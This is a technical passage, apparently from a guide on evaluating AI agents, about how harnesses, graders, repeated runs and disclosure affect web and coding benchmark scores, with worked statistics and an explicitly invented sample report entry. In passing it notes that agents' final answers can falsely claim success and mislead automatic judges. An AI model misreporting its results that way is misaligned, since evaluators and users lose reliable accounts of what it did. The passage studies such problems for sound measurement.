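Wu and colleagues add a script to each test page that records clicks on important buttons, text submitted in forms, and attempts to start a download or grant a permission. The script sends these events to the evaluator's server for scoring. This let them measure six open harness configurations and two commercial systems in the same way, without connecting to any agent's internal logs. Logs from the page also help explain failures. If the server receives two identical orders, the loop repeated an action, even if its own log doesn't show it.

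An evaluator can't add a script to the servers of a live site such as Amazon, so the closest substitute is to read the page through a browser the evaluator controls. Navi-Bench does this for restaurant bookings, with a short program that reads the selected date, time and restaurant from the page as the agent works. Where no such program exists, the evaluator's browser can at least take its own screenshots at the same points in both arms.

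Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL* releases individual results for 44 systems on 233 tasks, so agents can be compared task by task, but the entries need checking first. Amazon's Nova Act is listed at 63.5 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking appears twice, at 71.8 and 41.1 percent. Some systems have no result on some tasks, so averages can cover different tasks. A comparison should use only the tasks that both systems attempted, after confirming that both ran the same version of each.

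### How much the grader can change

The choice of grader can change a score by more than ten points. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, an automatic grader for Online-Mind2Web. Yutori lists both WebJudge and human-graded scores for three agents.

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
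| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 3.0 |

Gemini leads Operator by 7.7 points with human graders but trails it by 1.0 with WebJudge. Adding the same number of points to every WebJudge score wouldn't remove this disagreement, because WebJudge is much closer to the human verdicts for Operator than for the other two agents. We can't tell from the table which grader is right, because different groups of people graded the three agents and one group may have been more lenient than another.

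Yutori's figures for Claude need more caution because they combine separate runs. Sonnet 4 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 6 points in Browserbase's human-graded runs but trails it by 11.6 points in Yutori's own runs, graded with WebJudge. The grader, harness, browser and attempts all differed between the two sets of runs. Sonnet 4 also scores only 36.7 percent with SeeAct on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, 24 points below Browserbase's figure for the same model and benchmark.

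Graders can also reject correct work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3 percent, were wrong (95 percent interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in seven the task was impossible, for instance because a CAPTCHA blocked the agent. The audit found errors in 5 of 23 verdicts from WebArena and in none of 24 from WorkArena.

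If a grader marks 40 percent of an agent's tasks as failures and 10.7 percent of those verdicts are wrong, the share that Dong and colleagues found, correcting them would raise the success rate from 60 to 64.3 percent. The audit didn't cover attempts marked as successes, so it can't show how many points a full review would have taken away. If an evaluator reviews only failures, scores can only rise, and the arm with more failures has more chances to gain, so a fair review samples both successes and failures from each arm.

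Grading errors that affect both arms equally tend to shrink the gap between them. Suppose the true success rates are 65 percent in the vendor's loop and 59 percent in the open harness. A grader that accepts 85 percent of real successes and 5 percent of failures would report 57.0 and 52.2 percent, a gap of 4.8 points instead of 6. But if the grader accepts 90 percent of real successes from the vendor's loop and only 80 percent from the open harness, and still accepts 5 percent of failures from each, the gap grows to 11 points. This could happen if the vendor's product writes a fuller final answer, or if the open harness omits the screenshot that proves success.

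### Grading without knowing the loop

Blind grading reduces this risk. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, a 2026 study of web exploration, hides the model's identity from its automatic judge. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a similar method to settle disputes between its automatic checker and the official label, which disagreed on 81 of 814 attempts. A model from a different family judged each disputed attempt again, seeing only the instruction, the agent's log and up to ten screenshots.

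In a comparison of loops, a grader may recognise a product even when its name is hidden, from its writing style or the toolbar in its browser. To reduce these clues, the evaluator can put final answers into the same plain format, crop the screenshots, remove the agent's reasoning and show the attempts in random order. Removing the reasoning also keeps the evidence equal when a closed product doesn't supply its reasoning. Some clues will remain, since an agent that runs scripts leaves a different record from one that clicks.

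*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) ranks evidence by how much a grader should trust it: the state of the website, screenshots from before and after an action, the results of the actions, the final answer, and last, the model's own notes. It also keeps the original score beside the corrected one, so readers can see how much the review changed the score.

An automatic grader can save a lot of work, but the evaluator should check it against human graders in each arm separately. *Back to Basics* found that a language-model judge matched the human verdict on 92.2 percent of outcomes and a set of programmed checks on 88.9 percent. Each also passed some genuine successes that the other rejected. When most attempts fail, high overall agreement can hide a judge's tendency to reject good work. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), the judge agreed with human graders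 on 48 of 50 examples, but the humans marked only seven of the 50 correct. The judge passed six of those seven, but seven successes are too few to show how often it would reject good work.

Human graders also need checking. Akkil and colleagues wrote success criteria for every task and reached 95.9 percent agreement between annotators. But Yutori's internal evaluation scored Navigator n1.5 at 94.5 percent, and outside graders later raised that score to 97.3 percent. The same people should therefore grade both attempts at a task in a matched test.

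### Comparing the loops task by task

Suppose an evaluator runs one model once in each loop on 300 tasks and gets these results.

| | Open harness succeeds | Open harness fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's loop succeeds | 147 | 48 | 195 |
| Vendor's loop fails | 30 | 75 | 105 |
| Total | 177 | 123 | 300 |

The success rates are 65 and 59 percent. The 147 tasks that both loops solved and the 75 that neither solved don't affect the gap. It comes entirely from the $b = 48$ tasks that only the vendor's loop solved and the $c = 30$ that only the open harness solved:

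$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{48-30}{300} = 6.0 \text{ points}$$

The standard error of a paired difference is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{300}\sqrt{78-\frac{18^2}{300}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

and the 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 points.

An evaluator who had only the two success rates would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks:

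$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{300}+\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{300}} \approx 4.0 \text{ points}$$

That interval runs from about −1.8 to 13.8 and includes zero. The paired analysis is more precise because easy tasks tend to succeed in both loops and hard ones tend to fail in both, and pairing removes this shared variation in difficulty from the error.

The paired result is still weak evidence. By an exact test, 78 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 48 to 30 about 5.4 percent of the time. That is just outside the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, though another common method puts the result just inside it. The result is too weak to conclude that the vendor's loop is better, and it doesn't show that the two loops are equal.

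### What repeated runs add

Much of the disagreement between two loops can come from chance. In the example, the two loops disagree on 78 of 300 tasks. If repeat runs disagreed as often as they did in MultiVerse, 21.7 percent of the time, an evaluator who ran the vendor's loop twice would see different outcomes on about 65 of those tasks. Running the same loop twice is a useful check because it shows how much disagreement to expect when the loop hasn't changed.

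Repeated attempts reduce this noise. The evaluator averages the attempts in each arm for each task, takes the difference for each task, and calculates the standard error from how much those differences vary across tasks. If MultiVerse's rate applied to the example, 0.217 of the variance of 0.256 per task would come from chance between runs. The remaining 0.039 would come from tasks that really suit one loop better. With $r$ attempts per arm, the standard error is

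$$SE(r) = \sqrt{\frac{0.039 + 0.217/r}{n}}$$

The last column shows how often a test of each size would detect a true gap of six points.

| Design | Attempts per arm | 95% interval around a 6-point gap | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once | 300 | 0.3 to 11.7 | 54% |
| 300 tasks, three times | 900 | 2.2 to 9.8 | 87% |
| 300 tasks, five times | 1,500 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 95% |
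| 900 tasks, once | 900 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 94% |

New tasks are slightly more useful than repeats for the same number of attempts, but good web tasks are scarce, so most evaluators will have to repeat the ones they have. MultiVerse's rate may not fit other benchmarks. At that rate, the overall score on 300 tasks would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, close to the 1.73 Wu and colleagues measured over three runs. They used controlled pages and set the models' temperature to zero, so live websites may well produce more variation.

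Repeated attempts at a task don't count as extra tasks. WindTunnel tries each of 49 tasks six times per agent, and reports 275 successes in 294 attempts (94 percent) for Browser Use and 268 (91 percent) for OpenAI's computer use. OpenAI's agent failed all 12 attempts at two questions about a studio's services on one booking site, nearly half of its 26 failures. Browser Use, which also reads the page's code, passed 11 of its 12 attempts at them. Without these two tasks, OpenAI's agent would lead by 95.0 to 93.6 percent.

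The two tasks belong in the test, and they may reveal a real weakness in agents that rely on screenshots. But an evaluator who treated the 294 attempts as independent would overstate how well the result applies to other websites. Tasks on the same site often fail for the same reason, so calculating the uncertainty by site is safer. The evaluator can draw a new sample of sites at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap from all the tasks on those sites, repeating this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on the choice of websites. This estimate will be rough with eight sites and much better with Online-Mind2Web's 136.

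## Judging a published gap and reporting your own

Most readers come across a gap between two scores after the tests are over, when it is too late to match the arms. They can still estimate how much of the gap the harness might explain. Because many other differences can separate two scores for the same model, readers should work through these questions in order:

1. Did both tests use the same model version and reasoning setting?
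2. Did both agents attempt the same tasks, with the same dates and starting websites?
3. Did the same grader apply the same rule to the same kind of evidence?
4. Did both agents have the same budget of steps, time or money?
5. Do both scores count the same number of attempts per task?
6. Did both loops handle history in the same way, including the model's private reasoning?
7. Did anything else in the harness differ, such as the prompt, screenshots, actions or retries?

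Questions 1 to 5 concern the test, and a report can answer each in one sentence. History handling is part of the harness, but it comes before the rest of the harness because an evaluator can often match it with a single API setting. If an answer is no, the reader can estimate the effect from earlier measurements and continue with what remains of the gap. A missing answer doesn't count as a match.

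### Two scores for GPT-5.4

Steel, which provides browsers for agents, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with built-in computer use at 93.0 percent on its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard. Careerflow, which grades submissions to the benchmark's official board, lists Enhans's agent ACT-2, which also uses GPT-5.4, at 57.3 percent. The gap is 35.7 points. If each score comes from one run on all 300 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about 29 to 42 points, so chance can't explain it.

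| Question | GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer use | ACT-2 with GPT-5.4 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | GPT-5.4, setting not listed | GPT-5.4, setting not listed | Name only |
| Tasks | No results for individual tasks | Official submission | Unknown |
| Grader | Unpublished | Several human reviewers and a quality check | Unknown |
| Budget | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown |
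| Attempts per task | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown |
| History handling | Not listed | Not listed | Unknown |
| Rest of the harness | OpenAI's, unpublished | Enhans's | No |

Most of the gaps in OpenAI's column are based on a note by Browser Use, the company behind the open library of that name. Browser Use reports that OpenAI published the score without the judge, the harness or task-level results. Browser Use has an interest in the comparison, because its own cloud agent tops the same list with 97 percent. But it marks 6 of the 13 scores on the list as lacking public data, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI.

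Earlier measurements give a rough idea of how much the tasks and the grader could contribute to the gap. *Back to Basics* removed 20 expired or blocked tasks from this benchmark. If OpenAI did the same, its 93 percent score would mean about 260 successes on the remaining 280 tasks, or 87 percent of all 300. That would account for six points of the gap.

The grader could account for more of the gap. OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, tells submitters to give the automatic judge only the agent's actions, because false claims of success in the agent's final answer can mislead it. The group reports that its recommended judge gives success rates within 3.8 points of human graders on average, but for Yutori's Navigator the difference was 14 points. If OpenAI's judge scored 14 points higher than Careerflow's reviewers, and OpenAI also dropped 20 tasks, about 15 points of the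 gap would remain.

The wording of a grading rule can change a gap even when the judge stays the same. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) regraded a fixed set of web-agent runs. When they required recorded evidence that the agent had finished, rather than asking the judge whether it probably had, most of a reported lead could disappear, although the ranking stayed the same.

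A score of 93 percent is plausible, since Careerflow's reviewers have graded two other agents at over 97 percent. ACT-2's loop may therefore be lowering GPT-5.4's score. But a lower reasoning setting or a smaller step budget could have the same effect, so the published scores don't show that OpenAI's loop adds 36 points, or even 15. If OpenAI gave its trajectories to Careerflow for grading, readers could compare the two agents task by task under the same grader.

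### Cases where the harness made little difference

The robot navigation tests by Zhou and colleagues compare vendor-run and open loops most directly. They ran twelve models on the same 100 routes, first in the vendor's harness (the Claude Agent SDK or Codex) and then in the small open harness mini-swe-agent. They also ran seven of the models in two fixed workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, which control when to query the model and how to use its replies. The table shows success rates in percent.

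| Model | Vendor's harness | mini-swe-agent | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 48 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 52 | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7 | 60 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7 | 62 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 79 | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0 | 47 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3 | 53 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | 63 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 72 | – | – |
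| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 69 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 80 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 84 | 62 | 62 |

Mini-swe-agent scored higher with eight models and lower with four, and its average was 1.7 points higher. Each vendor score is the average of three runs, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 4.7 points, while each mini-swe-agent score comes from one run. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but differences of seven or eight could reflect how well the model fits the harness. The API settings and history handling also differed, so a loss from one change could have hidden a gain from another.

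Small differences in success have also appeared in coding tests. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open harnesses on 50 command-line tasks.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
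| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points in success rate but by a factor of about 40 in tokens per solved task. With only 50 tasks, the study can't rule out larger differences in success. The 95 percent interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

The factor of 40 may be partly a counting error. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn. A model normally processes its instructions, tool descriptions and history again on every turn, which should take far more than 750 tokens. Goose reports only one total, so it may leave out much of the input. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible factor but consider the ratio robust. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose totals include input, output and cached tokens, differ by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

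*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three open harnesses on a much larger task set of 642 software repairs, 51 of which form a "Hard" subset.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43 of 51 Hard) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

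The harness explained 0.29 percent of the variance in outcomes, and the model only 2.65 percent. Both shares are small because each attempt either passes or fails, so task difficulty and chance account for most of the variance. Converting the shares into points makes them easier to interpret. If the overall success rate is $p$ and a factor explains a share $v$ of the variance, the typical size of its effect on the success rate is

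$$\sqrt{v\,p(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.939$, this gives 1.3 points for the harness and 3.9 for the model. The harness effect was small, but about a third the size of the model effect.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had little room to improve, because they solved at least 95 percent of the tasks in every harness. Inkling had more room, and its scores differed by 7.5 points. It solved 21 of the Hard tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points.

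High scores can hide harness effects on web tasks too. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best models scored 98 percent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, they scored about two points higher at one-third to one-half of the cost. Rana and Ivanov compared using code with using a mouse on harder tasks in Odoo and found a 22-point difference in Opus 4.7's success rate.

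### Why the effect varies so much

The best-tested explanation is that a harness lowers scores most when it withholds something the model needs. In the navigation tests, Opus 5.5 lost 17 points in SmartWay and Fable 5.1 lost 21, probably because they could no longer decide when to look around, check their position or turn back. SmartWay's restriction of movement to suggested waypoints doesn't explain the loss, because the two models scored 83.7 and 81 percent when Zhou and colleagues imposed the same kind of waypoints in the vendor's harness. GPT-5.5, a weaker navigator, scored three points higher in SmartWay than in Codex, so a fixed workflow may help models that are bad at deciding when to look around, check their position or turn back.

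In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 100 coding tasks. Their minimal harness returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The full harness summarised old steps, retried failures and checked the model's work. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised the scores of three models by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models differed by 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness.

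This result is compatible with the small effect in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with nearly equal coding scores and designed their harnesses to differ, so the harness looks important relative to the model. Dan and colleagues used one clearly weaker model and three finished harnesses, all of which let the model run commands. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in their model rankings, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

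Both experiments changed several parts of the harness at once. Enomoto and colleagues came closer to isolating one part on web tasks by changing the page format and keeping the rest of the harness fixed.

The idea that models do best in a harness that resembles their training remains untested. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with the vendor's harness and one without it. The available comparisons give mixed results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, ran six models in six harnesses. Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 5, and Codex was the best for GPT-6 Astra, though it beat the team's own harness, EvoX, by only 80.2 to 78.5 percent. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks, and Codex didn't come first with any of the three GPT-5.6 models. On 26 tasks involving images or other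 media, Codex came first with two of the three models.

Task length is another plausible cause that these studies didn't isolate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their argument to long tasks, where a harness has more chances to lose information or recover from errors. Yet the harness mattered little in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where agents could work for up to 50 minutes on each task, possibly because a coding agent can easily reopen a file it has lost from its history.

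Stronger models may also depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much that score varied across harnesses. For nine of the ten models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For the small model Qwen3.8-27B, it differed by 39.2 points. A correlation across ten models doesn't show that strength is the cause. These scores also gave partial credit, while web success rates usually count only tasks completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the steadier average scores, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points, so a strong model's web success rate may still depend on its harness.

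### What to disclose

Readers can't predict the size of the harness effect, so they need to know what the harness did. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields, which they developed around coding agents. The last column lists suggested additions for web tests.

| Group | Main fields on the card | Additions for web tests |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | Browser service, country, starting website |
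| Tool | Tool list, formats, error messages | Screenshot size, coordinate system, batching |
| Context | Context limit, summaries, retrieval, lasting memory | Page format, retained reasoning |
| Scheduling | Stopping rule, retries, delegation | Response when the agent asks a question |
| Observability | Logs, traces, checkpoints | Events recorded by the browser or website |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checking | Whether a failed check restarts the task |
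| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | Rules for purchases, logins and CAPTCHAs |

The card has no fields for the model's reasoning setting, the grader or the number of attempts per task, so a report needs to add them. Many of these details fit in a leaderboard. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified board has columns for the step limit, the number of runs and whether several rollouts were used. Epoch AI's data export includes the reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget and estimated cost of each OSWorld 2.0 run.

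A card describes what the harness should do, which may differ from what it does. A harness that misplaces every click could still have a complete and honest card. Zhang, Sun and colleagues addressed part of this problem in Contrast, the evaluation framework they built for their EvoX tests. It passes model calls through a shared gateway, which checks whether the requests sent to the provider contain the agreed model, reasoning setting and output limit.

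Contrast divides the conditions of a test into three groups:

- Locked conditions follow rules fixed in advance. They include reasoning settings, output limits and network access.
- Shared conditions have the same value for every harness in a comparison. They include the model, the provider and the budget.
- Native conditions belong to each harness, and the evaluator records them without making them equal. They include the system prompt, tools, history handling and recovery from errors.

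This division lets evaluators compare finished products without removing the features that make them different. In a web test, the products would share the task text, browser service and grader, but each would use its native screenshots and page formats. Retained reasoning is harder to classify. An evaluator comparing products would treat it as native, but one comparing models might lock it. ARC Prize avoids the choice by publishing a score for each arrangement.

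Contrast also compares harnesses only on cases where all of them produced a valid result, which left 691 of the 792 planned combinations of task and model. This keeps the comparison even, but evaluators should report the excluded cases because they may be harder than the rest. EvoX, the team's own harness, came first with 56.2 percent, ahead of Pi with 55.9. The difference is about two cases, too few to establish that EvoX was better.

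The gateway works only if the evaluator can route the harness's model calls through it, which isn't possible when the vendor's servers run the loop.

### Secrecy and cost

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep some details private. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that vendors have "strong competitive incentives to differentiate at the runtime layer". A competitor could copy in a day a system prompt or a method for shortening history that may have taken months to develop. A vendor might also worry that publishing its safety instructions would help attackers get around them.

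These are reasonable grounds for withholding prompts and code, but they don't justify withholding the step limit, the number of attempts or the grader. A competitor would learn little from those facts, and readers need them to interpret the score. OpenAI published its step limit and parts of its prompt for OSWorld, and Google DeepMind published both of its AndroidWorld prompts, so some vendors already disclose this much. For the parts that stay private, a vendor can publish a version number and a hash. Readers could then tell whether the harness had changed between two scores, without seeing how it works.

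Disclosure doesn't prevent a vendor from testing twenty harnesses and publishing only the best result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave this problem open. A report can reduce it by stating how many harnesses the team tried and whether it tried them on the test tasks.

The cost of running both arms depends on the tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent $216 in model fees on their whole coding grid of three models and three harnesses. For web tasks, Princeton's HAL lists the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4 on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks as $246 on its *SeeAct* page and $1,577 on its *Browser Use* page. At those rates, two arms with one attempt per task would cost between about $500 and $3,200, and four arms with three attempts would cost between about $3,000 and $19,000. Correcting for the double counting that HAL announced on its *Online Mind2Web* page could halve these figures, but human grading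 would add to them. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a single arm with Opus 4.8 cost about $7,800.

An evaluator who can run only one arm can publish the result and trajectory for each task, so that another team can run the second arm and pair the results. OSU NLP releases its human verdicts for individual tasks partly for this reason, because cost, privacy or legal limits prevent some teams from running the full benchmark. On live websites, pairing results from different months is less reliable because the sites may have changed. A fixed reference agent can help detect such changes if the evaluator runs it alongside every new arm. One candidate is MolmoWeb 2, whose weights, training data and code the research institute Ai2 has published (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*). If its score falls by five points between two tests, the websites have probably become harder for agents.

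### A report entry for two arms

The following entry shows how an evaluator could report one model's results in both a vendor-run loop and an open harness. The results repeat the earlier example with 300 tasks, and the other values are invented. The entry separates what the evaluator measured from what the vendor stated.

| Field | Vendor-run arm | Open arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, September version (vendor's statement) | Model A, September version (logged) |
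| Reasoning setting | High (vendor's statement) | High (logged) |
| Harness version | Build 4.2; code unpublished | Version 1.8; code and hash published |
| Who makes the next model call | Vendor's server | Evaluator's program |
| Tasks | 300 from Online-Mind2Web, fixed text and dates | Same |
| Test dates and browser | 1–3 December 2026; evaluator's browser service, US | Same |
| System prompt | Unknown | Published in full |
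| Page input | Unknown | Screenshots, 1280 by 720 pixels |
| Actions | Clicks, typing and scrolling seen in browser log; full list unknown | Clicks, typing and scrolling |
| Output limit per reply | Unknown | 32,000 tokens |
| Time limit per task | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Step limit | Unknown | 100 |
| History handling | Unknown | Keeps all pages and private reasoning |
| Full attempts per task | 1 (browser log) | 1 |
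| Repeated model calls | Unknown | 41 resent after server errors |
| Questions from the agent | Fixed automatic reply | Same |
| Reruns after outside faults | 6 | 4 |
| Set-ups tried beforehand | Unknown | 3, on 20 separate tasks |
| Grader | Two people who didn't know the arm; a third settled disagreements | Same |
| Cost per task | $1.10 (bill); tokens unknown | $0.80; 410,000 tokens |
| Successes | 195 of 300 (65.0%) | 177 of 300 (59.0%) |
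| Tasks that only this arm solved | 48 | 30 |

The entry should say "unknown" wherever the evaluator lacks a value, because readers could take a blank to mean "none" and "default" to mean a setting they can look up. The browser log fills in some of what the vendor doesn't disclose. For instance, it shows that the agent never restarted a task, but it can't rule out hidden retries on the vendor's server.

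Below the table, the evaluator can state the result in two sentences: "Model A completed 6.0 percentage points more tasks in the vendor's loop than in the open harness (95 percent interval 0.3 to 11.7). The difference could come from the prompt, page input, history handling, repeated model calls or another part of the loop, and this test can't separate their effects."
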